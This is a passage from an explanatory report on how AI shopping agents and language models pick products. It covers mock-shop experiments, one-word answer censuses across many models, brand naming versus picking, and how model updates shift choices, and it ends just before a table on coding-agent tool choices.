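The logit model describes average behaviour on pages where many features vary at once. Allouah and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which all eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper or had a rating 0.1 stars higher. That listing has no disadvantage, so choosing any other counts as a failure. An agent that chose at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

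| Failure rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listing 1% cheaper | 0.5% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| One listing rated 0.1 stars higher | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0.0% |

When one of eight otherwise identical products was rated a tenth of a star higher, Gemini chose it every time, GPT-4.1 85% of the time and Claude 71% of the time. The models' logit weights predict rates of only about 20% for Gemini, 25% for GPT-4.1 and 19% for Claude.

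The most likely explanation is that the agents decide differently when the options are nearly the same. On a varied page, a rating advantage of a tenth of a star is one consideration among many. When nothing else distinguishes the products, a model that notices the advantage will choose the higher-rated product almost every time. The logit weights and the position table are therefore poor guides to how an agent would choose between near-identical staplers, because the researchers estimated both on pages where the products differed.

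The models also miss different things. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never overlooked a 1% discount but overlooked the better rating in more than a quarter of trials. On varied pages, GPT-4.1 puts more weight on ratings than the other two models do, but it still overlooked the higher rating about one time in seven.

### More models and a human comparison

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* tests a much larger set of models, using a tool it introduces called ABxLab. The tool intercepts each web page before the agent sees it, changes a price or rating or adds a persuasive phrase, and records what the agent does next. Researchers can use it on an existing shop, whereas ACES needs a purpose-built one.

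The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 experiments. Some experiments used the products' original prices and ratings, some matched the ratings across products, and others matched both ratings and prices. Matching shows whether an influence still works when the agent has no better reason to choose a product. The phrases drew on consumer psychology and included appeals to authority, incentives, evidence of popularity and claims of scarcity.

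Order, rating, price and persuasive phrases all had large effects on the agents' choices. The phrases consistently shifted choices even between otherwise identical products. The researchers conclude that the models follow "brittle simple heuristics". This fits the tie-breaking in ACES, because a model following a rule such as "take the higher rating" would make the same choice every time until a small change on the page made it switch to another rule.

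ABxLab also tested people, whose choices shifted far less than the agents' in response to the same changes. The price result seems to conflict with ACES, in which Allouah and colleagues estimate that a 1% price increase reduces a small-share product's sales to AI agents by about 1.6 to 2.2%, and note that published estimates for human shoppers are broadly similar. But the human estimates come from other products and settings. ABxLab's comparison is more direct because it gave people and agents the same manipulations.

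Part of the gap may come from how much people differ. Suppose half the people in a study always buy the cheaper product and the other half always buy the better-rated one. Cutting the price of the cheaper product further would then change nobody's choice. Thousands of runs of a single model are more like thousands of visits by one shopper, so a change that sways the model once tends to sway it again. If so, a low average sensitivity in people doesn't mean that each person is hard to influence.

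One model also cannot simply stand in for the average shopper. ACES has no human participants, but its three models weigh ratings, badges and position so differently that at most one of them could match the human average for each factor.

### Smaller tests from autumn 2026

Slobodan Manic, a columnist at Search Engine Journal, ran two more recent tests. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models made 1,980 picks from the same 20 products on Shopify, a platform for online shops, and each model chose a different product most often.

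That result suggests that a model's family name is a poor guide to what an agent will buy, but a list of each model's most-chosen product is weak evidence without the share of runs in which the model chose it. If three copies of one model chose evenly among all 20 products, their most-chosen products would all differ about 86% of the time by chance. If the model had one clear favourite, all three copies would almost certainly agree on it. The concentrated choices in ACES make an even split unlikely here, although ACES used other models and products. Even without an even split, the models' shares might differ only slightly.

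In the other test, nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times (Manic, 2026, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*). Overall, they bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, but Claude Opus never did.

Here the gap between models is too large to be noise. If each model had an equal number of runs and met the fake deal in all of them, Claude Opus avoided it all 684 times, which puts its true rate of buying it below about 0.5%, while the other eight would average about 42%. However, Manic measured how well the models spot a trick, which is closer to competence than to taste, because a fake deal has a right answer, unlike a choice among eight adequate staplers. The two are related in practice, because a user who asks for "a good present" also lets the agent decide how suspicious to be of a bargain.

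Another result from the same month seems to point towards agreement between agents. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and The Prompting Company gave shopping agents broad requests. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026), when one agent chose a product, at least one other agent also chose it 73% of the time.

When there are several agents, it is easy for one to match "at least one other." With five agents, the figure would be about 73% even if any two matched only 28% of the time, assuming the matches are independent. The result is therefore compatible with frequent disagreement between any two agents. It is also weak evidence of how models choose from one fixed list, because agents given a broad request may first have to find the products.

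### Same direction, different winners

A text-only version of ACES tests whether the differences depend on the screenshot. The model receives a numbered list of products with their prices, ratings and tags, much as a shop might send data directly to an agent. The table again starts each product at 10% and applies the weights from the slides by Allouah and colleagues.

| Tag and format | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
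|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick", screenshot | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Overall Pick", text list | 58% | 56% | 73% |
| "Sponsored", screenshot | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| "Sponsored", text list | 5% | 2% | 9% |

The direction stays the same in text, but the endorsement has a much larger effect. The format may not be the only reason, because the text prompt tells the model to consider "any special tags or offers" and the screenshot prompt does not. GPT-4.1 penalizes sponsored products the most, and far more than it does with screenshots, while Gemini's penalty is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

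When the products are listed as text, position still affects which one a model chooses, and the effect still differs between models. Among eight identical products, Claude would choose the first about 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 27%. Gemini would choose the third most often, about 22% of the time. The differences in position effects therefore can't come only from how the models read images.

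A later poster by Allouah and colleagues extends the work to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. These models also prefer products that are cheaper, higher-rated, more reviewed or endorsed by the shop, and they avoid sponsored listings. They differ in which products they choose and which positions they favour. The general pattern therefore holds beyond the models first tested, but there is no reason to expect the exact percentages to stay the same.

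If one stapler is cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed than another, each of those advantages makes every model more likely to choose it, and only the brand, badges or position on the page could count against it. The models can differ more when the user has to trade one advantage for another. Suppose two staplers are alike except that one costs $10 and has 4.4 stars, while the other costs $20 and has 4.6. Based on the 2025 screenshot weights, with position left out, GPT-4.1 would buy the $20 stapler 63% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 46% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39% of the time. A user who asked only for "a good stapler" could therefore pay twice as much depending on which model they used.

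## Do models agree when they are given no list?

Models from different developers often give the same answer when they have to supply the options themselves. In the mock shop, they tended to favour different staplers even though they all saw the same eight. Without listings, a model has to rely on what it learned in training, and two large studies from October 2026 found that most models then give the same few answers. Neither study involved buying anything, but they are relevant to shopping because an agent often has to decide what to look for before it sees a shop's page.

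### One word from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) sent 96 short requests to 105 models from more than 20 developers. Ninety-five of the requests had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and the other was "Pick a word". Each model answered every request eight times, each time in a new conversation, which produced about 78,000 usable answers.

Any tree is a correct answer, so the request leaves the choice open, as "buy a good stapler" does. One-word answers are also easy to check for matches.

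| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Tree | oak | 95% |
| Tool | hammer | 95% |
| Car brand | Toyota | 94% |
| Vegetable | carrot | 92% |
| Any word | serendipity | 46% |
| Virtue | honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. Two answers drawn at random will match at least 90% of the time if one answer has a 95% share, and at least 34% of the time if it has a 58% share.

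The models aren't simply giving the most common English word that fits. "Potato" appears more often in English text than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Parikh calculated that a program picking from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is would give the models' top answer 12% of the time on average. The models gave it 63% of the time.

The one-word rule doesn't explain the agreement either. When Parikh dropped it, oak still came first in 95% of replies. Names of people are an exception. Picasso was the most common painter with the rule, at 59%, but without it the models most often began with Vincent van Gogh, whose name is harder to fit into one word.

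The 87 models from the major American and Chinese developers and from firms that sell to businesses agreed slightly more than the whole group did, so small, cheap models are not the cause of the agreement. The top answer's average share was 64% among these 87 models, compared with 56% among the other 18.

### How far each model departs from the rest

Parikh gave each model a *surprisal* score, which measures how unlikely its answers are, judging by what all the other models say. For an answer *a*, the score in bits is

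s(a) = −log₂ [ (count(a) + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here count(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers across all the models, including the one under test. Adding 1 to the numerator and V to the denominator keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

Suppose the other models gave 100 answers to "Name a tree": 90 oaks, 8 maples and 2 pines. The model under test gives oak seven times and willow once, so there are four different trees in all. Each oak scores −log₂(91/104), or 0.19 bits, and the willow scores −log₂(1/104), or 6.70 bits. The model's average for this request is 1.0 bits.

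A model's overall score, measured in bits, is the average over its answers in all categories. Each extra bit means the model's answers are half as likely among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1.13 and Grok 4.5 at 1.17. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30, and no other model scored above 3.68.

A model can get a high score because its steady defaults differ from the usual ones or because its answers vary from run to run. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76, partly because it gave gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most models give cheddar. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 3.23, largely because its answers vary more between runs. Its score fell to 2.03 when Parikh set the temperature to 0.

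Reasoning made the answers more conventional. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 of the models, and 22 of those gave more common answers with it on. The average score was 1.54 with reasoning and 2.10 without it.

Models in the same family also share some of their rarer answers. Parikh compared models on their uncommon answers and found that, for 56 of the 93 models with another family member in the study, the closest match came from the same family. A general tendency to give uncommon answers would explain only about 43 such matches. Families therefore have some preferences of their own, but these appear mainly in the minority of answers that differ from the most common one.

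### The second choice is often shared too

When models don't give the most common answer, many of them give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Apple made up 89% of the answers to "Name a brand" that weren't Nike, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables that weren't carrots. Some of these percentages are based on few answers, because if the top answer makes up 95% of about 840 replies, only about 40 others remain.

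Models also often give the same answers when asked for something unusual. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit". The models named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked just for a fruit, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. A shopper who asks several assistants for an unusual gift might also get similar suggestions, although this study didn't test gifts.

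### How the models compare with people

Many people would also say "oak", so agreement among models doesn't by itself show that they are more alike than people. Parikh compared the models' answers with data published in 2004, in which American students listed as many members of a category as they could. The comparison uses each student's first answer and covers 20 categories.

On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. For example, oak was the first tree named by 31% of the students, compared with 95% for the models. The models almost never gave some answers that were popular with the students. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it came up in only 3 of 828 model answers.

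The two exceptions were occupations, where the difference was tiny, and countries. Two thirds of the students named the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers. Students elsewhere would presumably have named their own country, so a sample from one country can make people look more uniform than they are worldwide.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The students knew they would give many answers, while each model could give only one. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious answer, since the models' average top share in them is 69%, well above the median of 58% for all 96 categories. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers.

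Each model also answered eight times, so a model that always repeats itself could inflate the figure. To check this, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete student data. The gap grew slightly, with the top answer receiving 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'.

### Naming a brand and picking one

The first brand a model names may not be the one it would recommend. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models for brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Each question had four versions. The first three told the model to name, choose or recommend a brand, respectively, and to reply with one name only. The fourth was a short conversation, such as "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?" followed by "Which one would you pick?"

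| What the model had to do | Answers that matched its own named brand | Categories, out of 42, where the models' most common brand changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | – |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

A model's "named brand" is the one it gave most often when it only had to name a brand, so the 89% measures how consistently it repeated that answer. When it had to pick, it chose that brand in only 31% of the answers that named any brand.

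The models mostly moved to the same new brand. When the models named a brand, the most common one made up 76% of answers on average, compared with 60% to 69% in the other three versions. The change also appeared among the models of all 12 developers with at least three models in the study.

| Category | Named | Recommended | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Nike | Brooks | Brooks |
| Smartphones | Samsung | Samsung | Google Pixel |
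| Laptops | Dell | Lenovo | Apple |
| Electric cars | Tesla | Tesla | Hyundai |
| Hotels | Marriott | Marriott | Hyatt |
| Watches | Rolex | Seiko | Seiko |
| Supermarkets | Walmart | Walmart | Aldi |

The named brands are mostly market leaders. Many of the picked brands are smaller and have a following among specialists or enthusiasts, but Apple and Hyundai are exceptions.

ChoiceEval, by Rienecker and colleagues, covers the categories in the first five rows and counts the brands in each model's top five. In each of these categories, at least two of their three models favoured the brand in the "Named" column over the one in the "Picked" column. The two studies used different models more than a year apart, so preferences may have changed in between. But Parikh's data show the same gap between naming and picking. A model's named brand was on its list of recommendations 83% of the time. When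 it was, it came first in 60% of cases, but the model picked it in only 37%. Choosing at random from the list would have given 30%.

An audit that counts mentions could therefore be wrong about what an agent is likely to buy. Of the four questions, the one about the final pick is closest to what an agent has to do when given an instruction such as "buy good running shoes".

The wording of the question still matters. Parikh reworded the request for a recommendation in two ways for 14 of the models, and the most common brand stayed the same in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. This looks much steadier than the lists that Jack and colleagues collected, which changed a lot after small rewordings. However, Parikh tracked only the most common brand across the group, while Jack and colleagues compared whole lists from single answers. Dropping the instruction to reply with one name had a larger effect than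 rewording the request, changing the most common brand in about 30% of categories when the models had to choose or recommend.

In one category, AI assistants, the answer depended heavily on who made the model. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models recommended it in 15%. But models don't seem to favor everything their developer sells. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other developers' models did.

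Claude models helped run both of Parikh's studies and draft the papers, and several were also subjects. Parikh has published the transcripts and code for the census, so other researchers can check its counts.

In a small test, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and asked it the two-part question in all 42 categories. The model never searched, and it moved away from the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the group had done so. The test covered only one model, but it suggests that a model can base its recommendation on memory even when it has access to current information.

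### Four agents that do search

Shopping agents usually search before they choose. *Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026) reports the test by Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company in which agents often selected the same products. The test covered four agents (Grok Bot, Muse, Instinct and Dots), with 1,270 prompts and 11,307 completed runs. Muse is Meta's agent, and Dots appears to be the OpenAI agent called Dot in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

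For broad requests, a product picked by one agent had a 73% chance of being the choice of at least one other. All four had the same top product in nearly a quarter of cases. Together, the two figures show roughly how often any two agents agree. Four picks can split in five ways:

| Split of the four picks | Picks with at least one match | Pairs of agents that agree |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 100% |
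| Three the same, one different | 75% | 50% |
| Two pairs | 100% | 33% |
| One pair, two others | 50% | 17% |
| All different | 0% | 0% |

This estimate assumes that each agent makes one pick per request and that both figures cover the same requests. If about 24% of requests fall in the first row and 73% of all picks have a match, any two agents must agree between 40% and 57% of the time. That is a lot of agreement for open-ended shopping, but two agents would still choose different products about half the time.

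The agreement is also uneven. If matches were independent, a 73% chance of at least one match would mean that any two agents agreed about 35% of the time and all four agreed about 4% of the time. The observed rate of agreement among all four is much higher, which suggests that some requests have an obvious favourite while on others the agents choose differently.

Some of this overlap may come from where the agents search. Muse, the only one of the four that fully shows its research, almost always begins with Meta's product catalogue and retrieves at most 50 options. When it also browses the web, it opens three product pages on average. Moore and Moore infer from the overlap that the other agents search a similarly small set. That is plausible, but shared brand associations could produce the same overlap, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

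A little more information about the user can reverse the choice. Between two hair stylers, the agents chose the Shark FlexStyle over the more expensive Dyson Airwrap in 91% of runs. They chose the Dyson in 51% of runs when the user had fine or colour-treated hair, and in 88% when the user needed the product every day. For general graphic design software, the agents chose Canva in 78% of runs and Adobe in none, but they always chose Adobe when the user wanted professional-level results. So a strong default for a short request may be a poor predictor of what agents choose when buyers explain what they need.

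Even agents that agree on a product may buy it from different retailers. EconoTimes reports that Grok Bot reached the cart in every attempt to buy from Amazon, while the site blocked the other three agents every time.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and The Prompting Company's customers include Google and NVIDIA. Their article tells businesses how to become an agent's default pick. Both firms benefit if businesses believe that agents have strong defaults and that sellers can influence them, so it would be useful for someone independent to repeat the test.

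### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that different models give similar answers. They collected open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, with 50 answers per model for each request. To compare the answers, they used an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content should get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* measures how close two lists are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

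Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. In one example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, most of their answers fell into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what we compare it with. Jiang and colleagues gave a baseline of between 0.1 and 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to exceed. Two answers to unrelated requests share no topic, vocabulary or format. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar, whether models or people wrote them.

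Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers judged whether two ideas were different. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the share, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

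One version of the original paper is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It calls the random pairs "only a reference for the similarity scale" and says they aren't a matched baseline. That is consistent with much of the criticism of the comparison, but the paper still concludes that models are strikingly alike.

Another of its measures is similarly hard to interpret, because nobody knows what result 25 truly varied writers would produce. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. If each model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were impossible to tell apart, the 50 answers would come from about 22. The observed figure of 8 lies between these two extremes.

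The critics did find strong agreement when they sorted the metaphors by what they compare time to instead of using embeddings. A river appeared in 90% of the original study's answers and in 80% of a new set from 15 models. They reject the description of the answers as two groups, because weaving appeared in only 3% of the original answers and the rest included many less common comparisons. They point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models are unusually uniform or just reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

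Parikh's two studies count exact matches, such as two models both answering "oak" or both answering "Brooks", so they avoid the problem of setting a threshold for similarity scores. The four-agent test also appears to count identical products. The census only partly meets the demand for a human comparison, because it covers 20 everyday categories and used a different procedure for people. The brand study and the four-agent test have no matched human group, so they show that models often agree on what to buy, but not that they agree more than human shoppers would.

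### Why agreement from memory can disappear in a shop

Models can share the same favourites and still make different choices from a page of listings. Two of the three models in the mock shop, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also in the census, where they scored 1.43 and 1.63 bits, close to the middle of the range. Yet in the shop, they favoured different positions on the page and gave different weight to badges and ratings.

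One likely reason is the size of the favourite's lead. Suppose a model scores Brooks 3 points above each of ten equally scored rivals. The formula that turns scores into probabilities then gives Brooks a 67% chance of being picked. If a second model puts the lead at only 2.5 points, Brooks's chance falls to 55%, but each rival's is still below 5%, so both models have the same clear favourite despite their different scores.

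Now suppose a shop offers two similar pairs of shoes. The first model scores pair A 0.2 points above pair B, so it buys A 55% of the time. The second model again differs by half a point and scores A 0.3 points below B, so it buys A only 43% of the time. The same half-point difference now changes which pair each model buys more often. Shops can produce many close calls like this because they often list good products at similar prices.

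A page also adds information that is missing when models answer from memory, such as each product's position, badges and exact price, and models weigh this information differently. The page may also not include the brand that all the models would have named.

Agreement also depends on whether a study counts brands, as Parikh did, or individual listings, as the mock shop study did. Two agents that both choose Brooks would agree in the brand study, but they could still buy different shoes in a shop that stocks a dozen Brooks styles.

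These explanations fit the evidence, but none of the studies tested them by asking the same models for a brand and then showing them a page that includes it. In practice, an agent may do both in one task. For example, four agents may all recall Brooks and search a shop for it, which rules out Nike before the page loads, but then choose different shoes from the results.

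## What changes when a new version is released?

A new version can change which product an agent buys most often, even when the shop stays the same. This kind of change, in which users move from one version to the next, is a *replacement*. Defaults can also change through *drift*, when a model keeps its name but starts to choose differently, or through a *trend*, when a series of releases shifts in one direction. The largest changes in shopping tests so far have come from replacement.

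### The same name, seven weeks later

Allouah and colleagues ran their mock-shop trials in early August 2025 and repeated them in late September with the same prompt and the same three models. The figures in the table are calculated from the weights they estimated each time. The top-row figures show how often a model would choose a top-row product if all eight products were identical, so 50% would mean that the row makes no difference. The badge figures again show how far the "Overall Pick" badge lifts a product that starts at 10%.

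| | Top row, August | Top row, September | Badge, August | Badge, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 78% | 24% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 66% | 43% | 50% |

Claude's and GPT-4.1's preferences hardly changed. Gemini's preference for the top row grew by about 7 points, the only change the team reports as statistically significant. Gemini's response to the endorsement also grew, by 2.8 standard errors based on the published figures. But the team compared 30 weights, and chance alone would produce at least one gap that large about one time in eight, so this is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison.

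The test doesn't show why Gemini's results changed. Google may have changed the model or the software around it. Because the test compares only two dates, it also can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

The one-word census gives a broader but blunter check. Parikh first questioned 44 models in July 2026. By the autumn, 41 of them were still available, and Parikh compared their July answers in 31 categories with those from September and October, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For two sets of answer shares P and Q, with M as their average, it is

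JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

H measures how spread out a set of answers is. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of shares are the same and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Nearly all of the apparent drift between July and autumn was sampling noise. The average divergence between the two periods was 0.031, but when Parikh split the same answers into two random halves, ignoring the dates, the halves differed by 0.028. For comparison, an agent that went from buying stapler A 60% of the time to buying stapler B 60% of the time would score 0.029. The most common answer changed in only two categories, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects.

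This result covers the 41 models as a group. If one model had changed every answer, the group's shares would have moved by at most 2.4 points, which this test would almost certainly miss. Two models could also have changed in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. The census is good evidence against a general shift over three months, but not against a change like Gemini's in a single model.

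*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did track individual models, though not in shopping. It had chatbots score the same items repeatedly over several weeks. For Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus, scores for presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62. On the same day, these models' scores differed from other models' scores by 0.67 to 0.88, except that the two Opus settings stayed close to each other. So a model's scores were usually closer to its own from almost a month earlier than to another model's from the same day.

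Mistral was the exception. Its difference from its own earlier scores rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. Nobody could have predicted that change from first-week tests alone.

### When one version replaces another

While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team reran part of the experiment with the same eight products in each category. They kept the prices and ratings fixed and shuffled only the products' positions.

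The best seller in several categories changed between a model's Preview version and the release that dropped that label. The most popular office lamp went from a TORCHSTAR to a SUNMORY, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa watch's share of choices fell by 25.1 percentage points, a Kenmore washing machine's by 25.6 and an MROCO mousepad's by 16.5.

Sampling noise can't explain swings of that size. If the trials were spread evenly over the eight kinds of product, each had about 1,000 trials with the old version and 500 with the new one. The margin of error on a change in share would be at most about 5 points.

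The effect of position changed too. In the logit model, the weight on the top row rose from −0.071 to 0.586. With eight identical products, the old version would choose from the top row 48% of the time and the new one 64%. The share of a product in the top left corner would have risen from about 9% to 16% without its seller doing anything.

The update moved the top-row share by 16 points, compared with the 7 points that Gemini 2.5 Flash later drifted with no change in its name. The comparison is rough because the figure for the update comes from a simpler formula that leaves out badges, prices and ratings. Drift may also have contributed to the difference between the versions, since their trials took place at different times.

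Other upgrades in the same study did not always make the model better at noticing what is on the page. The table shows how often each version failed to choose the listing rated 0.1 stars higher than seven otherwise identical ones.

| Family | Older version | Next version | Latest version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5: 57.3% | 3.7: 6.7% | 4: 28.7% |
| GPT | 4o: 71.7% | – | 4.1: 15.1% |
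| Gemini Flash | 2.0: 0.0% | – | 2.5: 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the better-rated product about four times as often as Sonnet 3.7. In the December 2025 revision of the paper, the team still concludes that agents have improved over time on tests with one clearly best choice. It found that they had not similarly improved at ignoring a product's position, which kept affecting their choices in ways that varied between versions.

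The team's later poster (Allouah et al.) compares newer models with one another but not with their predecessors. The 2025 Gemini test is therefore a single case, and we can't estimate from it how much a typical update changes a model's preferences.

### Can a different prompt undo an update?

The operator of a shop or app might hope to restore the old behaviour by rewriting its instructions. The best test of this, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), looked at a different kind of judgment. It had Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 review the same scientific papers, then changed the prompt and the software that ran the models.

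With no instruction about how strict to be, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When both models were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should rate papers accordingly, Opus 4.6 still accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Replacing the long system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate to 57% but didn't change any of Opus 5.5's ratings.

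No single change moved a model's acceptance rate by more than 25 points, and the gap between the versions was always at least 43 points. In a similar comparison without the instruction about strictness, two Gemini versions had acceptance rates of 92% and 29%. The sample was only about two dozen papers, but in the test with the stated acceptance rate, 19 did worse under the new Opus and none did better.

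This seems to conflict with the brand recommendations that Jack and colleagues collected, in which a light rewording changed a list about as much as switching to another company's model, but the two studies measure different things. A list of brands can lose two names and gain two others at random, while an acceptance rate averages over many papers, so random changes tend to cancel and the rate reflects how strict the model is. An update could likewise change how much price affects an agent's choices, even if its individual shortlists were already unstable. The 43-point figure can't be assumed to apply to choosing staplers, and Opus 4.6 and 5.5 are several releases apart.

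Prompts can change an agent's shopping preferences. When Allouah and colleagues told the models that the user was price sensitive, all three put at least three times as much weight on price. But telling them to ignore position did not significantly change the position effects in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row. A developer could probably correct an update that made an agent spend too much more easily than one that made it favour a different position on the page.

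### Two DeepSeek versions with one base

Versions can differ widely even when they share most of their training. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories in Parikh's census.

The earlier version was also far more repetitive. It gave the same answer in all eight runs in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. V3.2 sometimes named Esperanto or Swahili when asked for a language, and its answers for dance included the Charleston. The earlier version's surprisal score was 1.61 bits, half of v3.2's 3.23.

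Some of the 40 differences probably come from this wider spread. If a model gives six different answers in eight runs, its most common answer may have appeared only two or three times, and another eight runs could easily produce a different one. At temperature 0, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, so about two thirds of the gap disappeared. The update seems to have mainly changed how widely the model samples, though it also changed which answer the model ranks first.

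If an update only spreads an agent's choices more widely, the seller of its favourite product loses sales to many rivals, whereas if the update changes the agent's first choice, most of those sales go to one competitor.

The change didn't last, either. Two later releases, v4-flash and v4-pro, scored 1.89 and 1.81, much closer to v3-0324 than to v3.2. Extrapolating from the first two versions would have predicted an even more unusual v4.

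### Is there a direction over many releases?

Parikh also looked for a trend across releases in 58 models from six developers. A falling score means a family's answers are becoming more conventional. The last column gives the correlation between score and release order among models of similar size. A correlation of −1 would mean that every release was more conventional than the one before.

| Family | Early score | Later score | Correlation, similar size |
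|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 2.5-72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 releases: 1.20–1.57 | −0.70 (large models) |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 | +0.40 (large models) |

Four of the six families became more conventional. Claude did too at first, falling to 1.00 with Opus 4.5, but its fifth generation partly reversed the decline, with Opus 5 at 1.67 and Fable 5 at 1.76. DeepSeek went up and down.

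The six families together show a weak decline, with a correlation of −0.27 that is just statistically significant. But each family's releases include both large and small models. The Gemini scores above, for instance, start with a Pro model and end with a Flash model, so part of the fall could come from the change in size. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the overall correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. Leaving out Claude restores a clear decline, with a correlation of −0.40, but Parikh decided to try this after seeing the results, and dropping the family that doesn't fit a trend will almost always strengthen it.

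Most models in the census are recent, so they largely determine which answers count as common. This could by itself make old models look unusual. To test this, Parikh scored every model against equal numbers of models from three periods, and the ranking barely changed.

Where answers did become more conventional, the change was largest in categories with an obvious favourite. In categories where one answer made up at least 80% of the total, the newest model in each major family averaged 0.48 bits and the oldest averaged 1.04, which makes the newest models' answers about one and a half times as likely among the other models. In categories with no strong favourite, the newest models averaged 2.51 bits and the oldest 2.90.

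Even a real trend does little to predict the next release. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 are from the same company and generation, but they moved in opposite directions at their next update. Sonnet rose from 1.19 in version 5 to 1.98 in version 5.5, while Fable fell from 1.76 in version 5 to 1.30 in version 5.1. The 90% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case.

### Coding agents and the software they pick

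Choosing tools for a software project is closer to buying. When a developer asks a coding agent to "add a database", the agent chooses which product to install. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) recorded 2,430 such choices by Claude Code across three models, four types of project and 20 categories of tool, using prompts that never named a product.

The agent often wrote its own code instead of choosing a product. Ong and Vikati found this in 12 of the 20 categories. When asked for feature flags, which let a developer switch on parts of a program for only some users, the agent built a small system of its own instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, which sells one.

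Amplifying's follow-up, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, compares five Claude releases using 810 responses from each. The table shows how often each release wrote custom code.

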